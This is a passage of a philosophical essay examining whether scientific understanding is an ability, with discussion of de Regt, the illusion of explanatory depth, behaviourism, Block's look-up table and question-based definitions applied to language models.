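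5. The crucial extra ingredient is the skill of using knowledge, which other people can observe.
6. So understanding is, or at least involves, an ability, and we should assess it by performance.

**Truth.** Philosophers call a state factive if it requires truth. Knowledge is factive, because nobody can know something that is false. De Regt argues that if understanding is factive too, much of past and present science has failed to provide any. Textbooks often derive the behaviour of a gas by assuming that its molecules never collide, although real molecules collide billions of times a second. Even Omar, the student who can explain how bodies fall on the Moon, treats gravity as a force that pulls things down. According to general relativity, no such force acts on falling bodies, which follow the curvature of space and time.

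The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that understanding a phenomenon means grasping a correct explanation of it. His reply about idealised models is that an informed reader can tell from an idealisation which factors make no difference. For example, halving the volume of a thin gas at a steady temperature doubles its pressure whether or not the molecules collide with one another. A physicist who leaves out the collisions is in effect saying, correctly, that they don't matter here. On this reading, the physicist understands the gas because of the true part of the explanation and knows not to believe the false part.

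This works less well for a theory that its users believed outright. Kareem Khalifa, who argues that understanding is knowledge of an explanation, requires only that the explanation be approximately true. He also allows for degrees, from minimal to ideal understanding. On this view, Omar understands falling bodies to some extent, because distance, time and the strength of gravity are related almost exactly as he thinks. It is harder to say whether "a force pulls the body down" is itself approximately true. It may be a false statement that goes with very accurate numbers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* also discusses moderate positions on understanding a whole subject, such as the view that a person's central beliefs about it must be true but some peripheral ones may be false.

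Phlogiston is a more difficult case for both sides. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance of this name, and that a candle under a glass jar went out because the air could absorb no more of it. They could correctly predict that a larger jar would keep the candle burning longer. Strevens holds that they did not understand why the candle went out, since there is no phlogiston and the flame was using up oxygen. But if understanding is the ability to use a theory, it is difficult to deny that they understood something. On the test that Barman and colleagues propose, such a chemist would correctly answer the what-if question about the larger jar, but an examiner today would reject the explanation. So a performance test can require explanations to be true, and whoever writes the answer key decides how strict that requirement is.

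**Changing standards.** In the late seventeenth century Christiaan Huygens thought it absurd that bodies could attract each other across empty space, because he expected physics to explain motion by contact between bodies. Later generations of physicists used such attraction to explain the tides and the motion of the planets. De Regt takes changes like this to show that what counts as understanding depends on context. But standards for knowledge also vary with context. Particle physicists usually announce a discovery only when a chance result as strong as theirs would occur about once in 3.5 million tries, while psychologists have often accepted one in twenty. Few people conclude from this difference that knowledge is a skill. A defender of the knowledge view can therefore say that what it takes to understand something has stayed the same, and that only the explanations scientists accept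 have changed. Of de Regt's three reasons, this argument seems to me the weakest.

**Facts and explanations.** Everyone agrees that Ruth can know a great deal about falling bodies without understanding them. Those who reduce understanding to knowledge reply that she lacks the right knowledge, and that she would understand why bodies fall as they do if she knew the explanation. But someone who has only heard that the Moon's gravity causes the tides seems to know the explanation of the tides and still understand very little.

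Paulina Sliwa, who argues that all understanding is knowing, can answer that this person still has more to learn, such as how the Moon's pull raises the water on both sides of the Earth. On her view, someone who understands the tides better simply knows more about them. Stephen Grimm answers that knowing a cause involves more than accepting a sentence about it, because one must grasp how cause and effect are connected well enough to anticipate how a change in one would alter the other. Khalifa accepts that understanding takes skill but thinks it takes no special skill. To know an explanation scientifically, people already have to consider plausible alternatives, compare them and choose the best.

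De Regt can reply that extra facts don't help people who can't use them. Ruth could memorise ten more sentences about gravity and still not know which applies to a new problem. If Grimm and Khalifa answer that really knowing an explanation includes being able to apply it, then both sides expect someone who understands to be able to answer new questions, and they differ mainly over whether to call this ability part of knowledge. De Regt returned to the dispute in *Can scientific understanding be reduced to knowledge?* (2022), and Khalifa published a reply in the same volume.

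Even if de Regt is right that understanding is not a kind of knowledge, it doesn't follow that understanding is an ability. A mental representation can be inaccurate, so on the internal-model view, a physicist's understanding of gases could consist of having an idealised model in mind. We can't observe a skill directly either. We infer it from a sample of answers, as with Omar's exam score.

Barman and colleagues add in a footnote that we also test knowledge through abilities, by asking questions and never by observing a belief, so performance tests look reasonable whichever side is right about knowledge. But this also weakens the step from testing to the constitutive claim, because someone can test a belief by asking questions and still think the belief is a state of mind. McCoy, in *Understanding the Progress of Science*, likewise rejects the reduction to knowledge but describes problem-solving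 as a way of measuring how much people understand. The argument therefore supports the evidential claim, but it supports the constitutive claim only if we accept "is" in its conclusion rather than the more cautious "at least involves".

### The misleading feeling of understanding

1. People often feel that they understand something when they do not.
2. Asking them to explain it can reveal this.
3. So we should judge understanding by explanations and other performances, and not by the feeling.

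Most of the evidence for this argument comes from experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate their understanding of how things work. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who described the illusion in 2002, first taught participants to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts, participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, including zips and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them.

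After writing each explanation, they rated their original understanding again. Then they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and rated it again. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and rated their original understanding once more. Ylikoski reports that, across several studies, ratings dropped strongly as participants went through these steps, and many were shocked by how little they knew. The effect was much weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for the plots of films, and it did not appear for procedures, such as how to cook pasta.

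Keil suggests several causes. When a bicycle is in front of us, we can see how the pedals connect to the wheel, and we may mistake what we can see for something we remember. We may also know what a car's brakes do and assume we know how they work. We rarely have to explain such things, so we get few chances to discover our mistake.

Another possibility is that participants misunderstood the first question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker may ask "How does this work?" and want only to know which button to press. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, tested this idea with 83 students. Some rated their general understanding of a device, and others rated their understanding of its physical workings. With the more specific question,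 the illusion shrank for a zip and disappeared for a hand-operated air pump. Some of the original drop may therefore have occurred because people rated one kind of understanding at first and another later.

Other researchers have replicated the drop. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three studies with 607 people in total. The studies were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plans before collecting the data. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran three preregistered experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people. Ratings fell both for the item that participants had explained and for items they had not. After trying to explain how a zip works, for instance, people said they knew less about how snow forms.

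In the second experiment, some participants copied out a description of a room instead of writing an explanation. Their ratings also fell, by half as much as the ratings of those who wrote explanations. So part of the drop comes from giving a second rating, and another part may be a general loss of confidence. A lower second rating alone therefore doesn't prove that the first one was wrong.

*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion* (Meyers, 2024) reports further evidence from six preregistered experiments. Meyers used ChatGPT to judge the quality of participants' explanations and compared it with their earlier ratings of how well they understood each item. The larger the gap, the more those ratings tended to fall, but only for items participants had explained. This suggests that people notice particular failures, in addition to losing confidence more generally. Unlike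 Rozenblit and Keil, Meyers found the illusion for familiar film plots, but like them, did not find it for everyday procedures. In one experiment that included procedures among the other items, the illusion did not appear at all. The effect is real in many settings, but its size and range depend a good deal on how researchers test for it.

Scientists may be prone to the illusion as well. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, notes recent views that their understanding may not be so different from laypeople's. Ylikoski offers reasons to suspect this, as hypotheses that still need testing. Scientists working on an open problem have no expert answer to check their explanation against, and they rely on colleagues in other fields whose understanding they are poorly placed to judge. Journals also give detailed instructions for reporting data and methods but none for presenting explanations.

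The experiments give good reason not to rely on the feeling of understanding alone. They measure overconfidence, so they don't show that people can understand something without having the feeling. They also don't show that explaining is the right test of understanding, because the researchers assumed this when they designed the task. A mechanic who repairs bicycles every day may write a poor explanation of how the gears work. Ylikoski would say the mechanic has a tacit understanding that is enough for repairs but not for science.

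The argument supports the evidential claim and is compatible with the internal-model view, because having an inner model is different from feeling that one understands. Keil himself suggests, in discussing the bicycle, that people have less stored in their minds than they think. A failed attempt to explain a zip can reveal that someone lacks an accurate inner model of it.

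## The deflationary ontology: what the ability view says exists

The remaining argument for the ability view concerns ontology, the question of what exists. Barman and colleagues call their account of understanding "deflationary" and say it needs "less ontological baggage" than the traditional one. They give this claim a single sentence and think it matters less than how well their account fits the way we judge people. But if the claim is right, we learn something about what understanding is, and not only how to test for it.

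A deflationary account explains something in terms of more familiar things and adds nothing to them. In Ryle's example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices, and then asks where the university is. The university exists, and it consists of the places the visitor has already seen and the way they work together. The visitor mistakenly expects another building. On the ability view, you would make the same mistake if you knew everything that the student Omar can explain and work out about falling bodies, and then asked where his understanding was.

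The view removes only a special inner state of understanding. It keeps agents, tasks, dispositions and standards of correctness. Barman and colleagues require agents only to follow rules that they partly generate themselves, not to have free will. The view needs standards of correctness because Omar's ability is to give correct answers. Those standards depend on facts about how bodies fall and some agreement about what makes an explanation good.

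Other philosophers use "deflationary" for almost the opposite view. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call people who deny that language models have any mental states deflationists, and people who think at least some mental descriptions of them are correct inflationists. Barman and colleagues deflate the concept of understanding, which makes it easier for a language model to qualify. Grzankowski and colleagues defend a modest inflationism in a similar way. They think we can credit language models with knowledge or beliefs if we understand these in undemanding terms, but should be more careful about consciousness.

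### Behaviourism, functionalism and a claim about method

How much the ability view removes depends on how firmly it rejects inner states. Logical behaviourism rejects them most firmly. Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, traces it to philosophers in Vienna around 1930, who took mathematics as their model. Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had defined each whole number as a set of sets, so that two, for example, was the set of all pairs. Someone who accepts this definition can talk about numbers while believing only in sets. The logical behaviourists wanted to translate all talk about minds into talk about actual and possible behaviour in the same way. The translation succeeded in detail in mathematics, but Putnam points out that nobody ever carried it out for the mind.

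One obstacle is that behaviour depends on several mental states at once. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* gives the example of someone who wants an ice cream cone. That person will take a cone you offer, but only if they recognise it as ice cream and don't mind owing you a favour. We can't say what the desire leads people to do without mentioning their beliefs and other desires.

Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal role, meaning what typically causes it and what it causes in combination with other states. Anything that plays that role counts as that state, just as anything that turns on the heating when a room gets cold is a thermostat, whether it contains a metal strip or a chip.

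The weakest version of the ability view is the methodological claim that we can measure understanding without inspecting inner states. It leaves open whether understanding consists of those states.

| Version | What understanding is | What the version removes |
|---|---|---|
| Logical behaviourism | A pattern of actual and possible behaviour | Any inner state of understanding |
| Functionalism | Having states that play a certain causal role | The demand for a particular material or design |
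| Claim about method | Left open | Nothing, except the need to look inside |

Barman and colleagues need only the claim about method to build a benchmark. Their three conditions describe how testers can determine the degree to which an agent understands something, but don't specify what understanding is made of. They also object on methodological grounds to the assumption that understanding requires mental representations or consciousness, calling it "unfruitful when it comes to measuring" understanding. They reply to Floridi as a functionalist would, that mechanisms unlike the brain's might produce understanding. Elsewhere they sound like behaviourists. They suggest that the "crucial ingredient" of understanding is a skill and not a mental representation, and count it as an advantage that their account avoids the "enigmatic nature of internal mental states".

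The claim about method can't reduce what anyone's ontology includes, though. A thermometer lets us measure a room's temperature without observing any molecules, but the molecules still exist and the temperature still depends on their motion. Likewise, if understanding is an inner model that exams detect, using exams doesn't change how many inner models exist. Barman and colleagues can claim a smaller ontology only if they accept behaviourism or functionalism, and their benchmark requires neither.

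Brains store information and language models have parameters, whatever understanding turns out to be. Someone who identifies understanding with some of these states therefore adds no new kind of thing to the world. The ability view drops the requirement that everyone who understands must have such states, but it drops an entity only if a rival view includes something beyond these states.

### Super-Spartans and silent physicists

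Putnam attacked logical behaviourism by imagining a community of "super-spartans". They feel pain as we do and dislike it as much, but they think it important not to show it. After years of training they never wince, scream or sweat, and they mention their agonies only in pleasant, even voices. He then imagined people who won't even admit to having pains. One of them may think the pain is intolerable while pretending not to know the word "pain". If this story makes sense, no behaviour follows from the bare fact that someone is in pain.

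A behaviourist may object that nobody could test such a story. Putnam replies that we could test it with evidence from the brain. Suppose scientists discover waves coming from human brains and find a simple way to decode them into people's unspoken thoughts. If the same code turns a silent person's waves into coherent complaints about pain, the best explanation is that the person is in pain. Astronomers similarly identify elements in the Sun from its light, without taking a sample.

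The same point applies to understanding. Suppose Omar joins a sect that considers it shameful to show any knowledge of physics, and from then on he answers every question about falling bodies with nonsense. He will score zero on any benchmark on the topic, but he still understands why bodies fall.

A follower of Ryle can reply that Omar still has the relevant dispositions, because he would answer correctly if he left the sect. Block makes this reply more precise by distinguishing a disposition from a capacity. A disposition is a list of statements of the form "if someone asks question i, the agent gives answer o". A capacity adds an inner state to each statement: "if the agent is in state s and someone asks question i, the agent gives answer o". For Omar, s includes wanting to answer. He has lost the disposition to explain why bodies fall but kept the capacity. Block adds that a machine could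 also be intelligent but not act intelligently, if its programming made it believe that doing so was against its interests.

Barman and colleagues can accept this reply because they talk about abilities. But accepting it moves them away from pure behaviourism, since their account now mentions inner states such as wanting. A functionalist concedes nothing by accepting it, because functionalists already define pain and understanding by what these states cause together with other states, such as a belief that it is shameful to answer.

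Super-Spartans also pose a problem for only half of the ability view, since they show that someone can have a mental state without displaying it. The other half says that anyone with the full ability understands, and the matching counterexample would be a person who pretends perfectly. It is easy to imagine someone faking pain, but Block points out that it is much harder to imagine someone with no intelligence faking intelligence in response to every possible question, since the faking seems to require intelligence. The same seems true of faking an understanding of physics. Block therefore uses a machine that retrieves stored replies as his counterexample.

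### What lies behind a disposition

Two glasses may look the same even though only one would break if you dropped it. Most people assume that something about the glasses themselves, such as tiny cracks in one, explains the difference. It seems that Omar and Ruth, the student who has only memorised the law, must also differ in themselves. If Omar's understanding explains why he gets the answers right, we might expect it to be whatever gives him his ability, not the ability itself.

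Ryle denied this. Block quotes him as saying that "to possess a dispositional property is not to be in a particular state". In Ryle's view, a glass's brittleness is simply the fact that it breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking. We can still say that the glass broke because it was brittle, but this means that the breakage was typical of the glass and that the blow need not have been unusually hard. Likewise, "Omar got it right because he understands" means that his answer was no fluke and that he would do well on similar questions. This is useful to know, but it doesn't explain what makes him reliable.

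A functionalist can fill the gap by saying that a state underlies Omar's ability and causes his answers, but that states of other kinds could play the same role in other agents. A wine glass, an icicle and a biscuit are all fragile, although different structures make them so. The claim about method is also compatible with this view, because an examiner can accept that every ability has some basis and let others find out what that basis is.

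Some concepts work differently from fragility. In Putnam's example, when scientists found that a virus causes polio, doctors concluded that some patients who had shown all the symptoms had never had polio, because the virus was absent. Putnam thinks the doctors were not changing the meaning of the word, because they had always used "polio" for the disease that normally causes those symptoms, even before they knew what it was.

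If "understanding" works like "fragile", anyone with the right abilities understands, whatever the basis of those abilities. If it works like "polio", scientists might discover what normally gives people those abilities and then conclude that some agents with excellent scores don't understand. A deflationary account depends on the comparison with "fragile" being right, and Barman and colleagues assume that it is. Their point about many possible mechanisms doesn't settle which comparison is right, since Putnam allows that doctors might have found two or three origins for polio.

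### Does know-how depend on knowledge?

Ryle thought of know-how as an ability, and de Regt relies on a similar idea when he says that understanding requires a skill in addition to knowledge. In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) argue against Ryle that knowing how to do something is itself a kind of knowledge of facts. On their view, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim. If they are right, explaining understanding by know-how still assumes knowledge of facts, along with whatever inner states that knowledge requires.

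Part of their case is linguistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* compares "Marie knows how to play the piano" with "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper". Mary knows a fact that answers the question of where to find one, so by analogy Marie knows a fact that answers the question of how to play. They also answer Ryle's argument about an endless series of rules by saying that people often act on what they know without consulting anything. For example, you can use your knowledge that turning the knob opens the door while thinking about lunch. In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) argues that knowing a fact seems unrelated to skill only because people wrongly imagine it as pure contemplation.

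Ryle's followers reply that knowing the fact isn't enough. Suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and tells you, correctly, that you could swim like that. You now know that this is a way for you to swim, but you may still not know how to swim. Defenders of Stanley and Williamson answer that you don't yet know the fact in a practical way. Critics find this obscure, and some suspect that "in a practical way" just means "with the know-how". Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, says that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously.

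One attempt to clarify the idea compares practical knowledge to a computer program, which breaks a task down into the smallest steps that a particular machine can carry out. On this account, anyone who represents swimming practically can carry out each step and so has the ability to swim, which brings the two sides much closer together. Ordinary knowledge also seems to involve abilities. Emily Sullivan argues that it does, since you know that a traffic light is red only if you would have noticed had it been green.

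If know-how turns out to be knowledge of facts, little changes for a functionalist, who can treat that knowledge as one more state with a causal role. It is a bigger problem for a Rylean, because an ability that depends on knowledge is no longer the bare disposition that was supposed to replace inner states. The claim about method holds either way, because we can test whether people know how to swim by putting them in a pool.

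Both sides agree that an ability can fall short of know-how. In an example from Katherine Hawley, Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she taps on the packet without noticing, and the tapping annoys him. She succeeds every time she tries and would pass a test that only counted successes, but she doesn't know how to annoy him. To expose her mistake, we would have to change the circumstances, for example by hiding the packet or asking her what would happen if she smoked without tapping. An account of understanding based on abilities therefore has to include success under changed circumstances, as Barman and colleagues' third condition does.

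### Representation in through the back door

Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, holds that to understand something is to have a mental representation of it that you could manipulate in useful ways. For example, Omar can lower the strength of gravity in his mental model and see what happens to the fall. This account requires an inner state, but whether that state provides understanding depends on its practical effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grimm similarly compares such representations to "mobile" maps, on which a change to one part changes the parts that depend on it.

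*Does GPT Really Get It?* (Reid and Vempala, 2024) turned Wilkenfeld's account into a test of how well people and language models understand algorithms. An agent knows an algorithm if it has a representation of the algorithm in long-term memory, and the test measures how well the agent can manipulate this representation to answer questions. One example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. You divide the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and continue until the remainder is 0. For 24 and 15 the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the answer is 3, the last remainder before 0.

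A harder question is which number below 55 makes the method take the most steps when paired with 55. The answer is 34, because 55 and 34 are neighbours in the Fibonacci sequence, and dividing the larger neighbour by the smaller leaves the next number down the sequence as the remainder. Reid and Vempala note that an ordinary script could run the method, list its steps and write out its code, so at their higher levels they ask for examples, explanations and the effects of changes. But they score only the answers, and they assume that a representation exists without placing conditions on its structure.

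Barman and colleagues end up in much the same position as Wilkenfeld, even though they name him among those they disagree with. Their first condition is that an agent must have "a sufficiently complete representation" of the phenomenon. This seems to require a particular mental representation, which they had argued understanding doesn't need.

They can avoid the contradiction by taking "representation" loosely. They accept information from a database, so the representation need not be mental, just as a tourist can find the way around Manhattan with a paper map. But then "information" would have been a better word, and the condition doesn't support the idea that understanding involves an inner model.

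Taken literally, the condition treats correct answers to what-questions only as evidence that an agent has a representation. An agent might lack the representation and still answer correctly through lucky guesses. Their description of what-questions as one way to measure the condition, possibly among others, fits this reading, since it makes sense if the representation is something separate that a test detects. In that case, their framework is a claim about method and still includes the inner state they wanted to do without.

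### Ockham's razor and the extra ingredient

Gilestro (2026), in *The Mimicry Trap*, gives a fuller argument for doing without an extra inner ingredient. It relies on Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more entities than we need. The claim that a machine only mimics intelligence implies that the machine lacks some property that would make its behaviour genuinely intelligent. Gilestro asks what this property is. If nobody can say what observable difference it would make, its only purpose is to protect the verdict that machines don't have it. Gilestro applies the same reasoning to "real understanding".

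We can state the point with Bayes' rule. Let E be the claim that a system has the extra ingredient, and let D be everything we find out about its behaviour and its inner workings. Then:

odds of E after seeing D = odds of E before × (probability of D if E is true ÷ probability of D if E is false)

If D is equally likely either way, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. Sceptics who start 99 per cent sure that the ingredient is missing will still be 99 per cent sure after any number of tests.

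Gilestro accepts some things we can't see, such as electrons and genes, which help to explain many different observations. Gilestro puts mental states in the same group and contrasts them with phlogiston and vital force. Phlogiston is a poor example of an idle posit, because chemists drew predictions from it and gave it up when some of those predictions failed.

The razor therefore doesn't rule out the inner model that defenders of the internal-model view propose, because positing such a model can be justified by the failures it explains. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor has good reason to suspect that the student memorised the answers. Suppose that students without a general grasp of arithmetic fail an unfamiliar question 70 per cent of the time, and students with one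 fail it 10 per cent of the time. If the tutor began with even odds, a single failure lowers the probability that this student has the general grasp to 12.5 per cent. Gilestro would accept this kind of scepticism, since the sceptic specifies in advance which evidence would count.

A defender of the ability view can say that the student simply lacks a general ability to do arithmetic. That describes the failures correctly, but the tutor's hypothesis also explains why they occur together and predicts that the student will do well whenever a teacher reuses an old question. This is a reason to posit the inner state.

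Facts about a system's insides can also show that a failure means less than it seems to. Earlier language models often gave the wrong number when asked how many r's are in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues point out that such a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so has no direct access to the letters. They compare this to a problem with eyesight rather than thinking. An examiner could not tell which kind of problem it was from the wrong answer alone, but could test the explanation by typing the letters separately.

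## Look-up tables that give the right answers

If understanding consists of certain abilities, then anything with those abilities understands. In 1981 Block attacked the same idea about intelligence, the view that it is "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any remarks whatever. Block described a machine that replies sensibly to whatever you type but has no intelligence at all. By intelligence Block means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than other people.

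### A reply to everything

The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour, taking turns, is enormous but finite, because there are only so many words and a limit to how many anyone can type in that time. In this thought experiment, a team of programmers records on tape every such conversation in which the second person's remarks are sensible. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

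When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types out the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is up. Block's argument then runs as follows:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, then whatever has this capacity is intelligent.
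2. The machine has this capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. So intelligence is not this capacity, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about.

One objection to the second premise is that the machine can only converse for an hour. Block replies that the programmers could prepare it for a test of any fixed length, and that people have limits too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years.

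The third premise is more controversial. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" because one of the programmers thought of any clever pun it makes. He compares it to a chess player, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other, so the grandmasters are really playing each other, though each seems to face a brilliant opponent.

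Block thinks that if engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, not its designers'. The conversation machine is unintelligent because all it does is match sentences and read out the next one. Copying its programmers isn't the basic fault, since the machine would be just as unintelligent if the same tapes had come into existence by accident, with no programmers. Block admits he has no good account of the richer processing that intelligence requires, but thinks a counterexample doesn't need one, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better definition.

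Block's argument rules out only one way of producing behaviour. He thinks that Martians who behaved like us could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. So the argument is compatible with the point that different mechanisms might produce understanding.

The same argument applies to science. Suppose that instead of conversations, the table contains every question about falling bodies, including what-if questions and requests for explanations, with a correct answer to each. No examiner could tell its answers from those of Omar, the student who can work out how bodies fall on the Moon. If the table doesn't understand falling bodies, the constitutive claim is false, since the table performs perfectly, but the evidential claim could still be true, because good evidence can sometimes mislead.

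### Asking about 2.5 seconds

Chen and colleagues illustrate this problem on a small scale with two programs, which they use to compare accounts of understanding. LOOK-UP stores measurements of how far an object fell in one second, two seconds and so on. EQUATION computes d = ½gt². In one test, LOOK-UP gives the correct distance for 83 per cent of the fall times and EQUATION for 76 per cent. LOOK-UP can do better because the measurements include the effect of air resistance, which the formula leaves out. The imaginary Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding. Dr Decode, also imaginary, prefers EQUATION because the formula captures how distance depends on time.

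Someone who holds the ability view doesn't have to agree with Dr Benchmark, because an ability extends beyond the cases in one test. Suppose LOOK-UP lists only whole seconds and we ask both programs about 2.5 seconds. LOOK-UP has no entry for that time, while EQUATION calculates ½ × 9.81 × 2.5² and gives 30.7 metres. Someone who holds the ability view can therefore credit EQUATION with understanding that LOOK-UP lacks, without mentioning EQUATION's formula.

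The test is easy to beat, though. If a programmer lets LOOK-UP average the two nearest entries, which without air resistance would be 19.6 and 44.1 metres, it will answer 31.9 metres, only 4 per cent too high. EQUATION also fails if the new case is different enough. For a fall of 30 seconds it gives about 4,400 metres, but a skydiver covers roughly a third of that, because air resistance soon stops the acceleration. Neither program can explain anything, so both would get every why-question wrong on the test Barman and colleagues propose.

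A bigger table is a more serious difficulty because questions about new cases expose only tables with gaps. A table that lists every hundredth of a second up to ten seconds has only 1,000 entries, yet it covers every time in that range to the nearest hundredth. Block's table has no gaps, so it would pass every such test.

### Ten billion Earths

One reply is that a complete table for a whole subject could never exist. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible exchanges of 20 words. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could store one exchange, the table would need ten billion Earths. Leaving out the exchanges that are nonsense, as most are, wouldn't make the table small enough. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far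 more than the number of particles in the visible universe.

Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. Suppose someone defines a forged banknote as one that experts can tell from a real one. A perfect forgery would refute this definition even if nobody could ever print one. Similarly, a table that answers every question without understanding would refute the claim that understanding simply is the ability to answer questions, even if nobody could build the table. Block adds that the limit on storage comes from physics, not psychology. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a human head, and our own minds could work as they do now.

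This seems right about the constitutive claim, provided we trust the judgement that the machine lacks intelligence. We have some reason to be cautious about that judgement, because we probably imagine the machine as something like a large filing cabinet, and nobody has experience of a device with 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries.

The size of the table matters more for the evidential claim. A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If it does well on questions drawn at random from 10⁶⁰ possible ones, we know from its size that it isn't storing a separate answer to each. But size doesn't rule out a table when the range of questions is small. A table could easily cover a school exam that reuses a few thousand standard problems, or the first ten seconds of a body's fall.

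### Counting the bits

Another reply makes economy part of the definition. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, holds that an agent understands something only if its model of the target compresses the data. Freeborn measures this with a standard tool from information theory, minimum description length. If D is the data and H a hypothesis about them, H achieves genuine compression only if

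L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Here L(D) is the number of bits needed to list the data, L(H) is the number needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to record what the hypothesis leaves unexplained.

Suppose we have 1,000 measurements of falling bodies at 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits in all. If the formula d = ½gt² takes 200 bits and each measurement's departure from it takes 5, the total is 200 + 5,000 = 5,200 bits, about a quarter of the original. A table that repeats the measurements saves nothing, so by this criterion it shows no understanding. The formula saves bits only when there are at least 14 measurements. With 13, the table takes 260 bits, while the formula and its corrections take 265.

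Freeborn takes a historical example from astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets and could predict new ones by filling in the gaps. Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from ellipses and a few laws, so he understood more than Brahe.

Freeborn acknowledges that compression alone isn't enough, because a short rule can exploit an accident of the data, as BERT did by relying on words such as "not". Freeborn therefore also requires that the regularity hold in other data from the same source.

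The criterion may abandon the ability view, because it distinguishes between systems with the same abilities. If a complete table and a formula give the same answer to every question, the criterion separates them only by what each one stores. Block made this objection to Daniel Dennett's earlier proposal to add a condition to the definition of intelligence. The condition, which came from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, was that an intelligent system must avoid searches that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block replied that anyone who adds such a condition has already conceded that inner processing matters. Chen and colleagues likewise classify a later theory of Wilkenfeld's, which identifies understanding with compression, as a hybrid of the internal-model and ability views.

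Block also doubted that the condition would exclude every unintelligent machine. One possible exception is a computer that tracks every particle in your body and works out what your fingers would type. It could keep solving the same equations for years without explosive growth, and it would produce your philosophical remarks, but Block thinks it is arguably only calculating how particles move. He admits that his argument for this is incomplete, and the case is less clear than the table's because the computer does a great deal of processing.

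Requiring compression is still a small concession. An agent must store much less than a full list of its answers, but it doesn't need a human brain, consciousness or a particular kind of model. Someone who rejects even this requirement can accept that the complete table understands. They might soften this by attributing the understanding to the programmers and the table together, as a distributed system in Chen and colleagues' terms. But the table would work just as well after the programmers had died, and a table that arose by accident would never have had programmers.

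### A thousand questions or one explanation

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, stay with abilities and define understanding entirely by the questions an agent can answer. They begin with a scope, such as arithmetic at the level of a 15-year-old. The scope consists of a set of questions, a probability that each one comes up, and a rule that scores every answer from 0 to 1. A score of 0 marks an answer as ridiculous. "I don't know" is a ridiculous answer to 1 + 1 but an excellent one to a famous unsolved problem. An agent understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

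- its average score over all the questions reaches a pass mark, for example 0.7;
- the chance of a ridiculous answer is below a very low limit, for example 1 in 1,000.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham draw on the philosophical tradition of pragmatism, in which a concept's meaning lies in its practical consequences. They think that once we know how well an agent answers questions, looking inside it adds nothing useful. Their definition therefore implies that a complete look-up table understands.

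We can't ask every question in a large scope, so we have to work out how far to trust a random sample. If an agent averages 0.9 on 100 questions, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true average is above 0.81. With 10,000 questions, that bound rises to 0.89. Rare blunders are harder to rule out. To have a 95 per cent chance of getting through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, an agent must give one less than about once in 2,000 questions. After 1,000 questions without a ridiculous answer, we can be confident only that the true rate is below 3 in 1,000. It takes about 10,000 such questions to show that the rate is below 1 in 2,000. If people judge the answers at $10 each, that test costs $100,000.

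Explanations can make the test much shorter. There are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, and an agent that states a correct method for long multiplication has in effect told us how it would multiply all of them. Leyton-Brown and Shoham imagine a scope that is half multiplication and half literature. Once the agent has given its method for multiplying, the examiner can limit the questions to literature. Each literature question then narrows the estimate of the average score as much as four questions drawn from the whole scope. An examiner therefore has good reason to ask why-questions even if only correct answers matter.

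Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that the saving depends on assuming that the agent used the method it described and would use it reliably on the other questions. The first assumption is about what happens inside the agent. A student could recite the rules of long multiplication while copying each product from a neighbour. The examiner could check by asking for more products with the neighbour out of the room, but that means going back to sampling.

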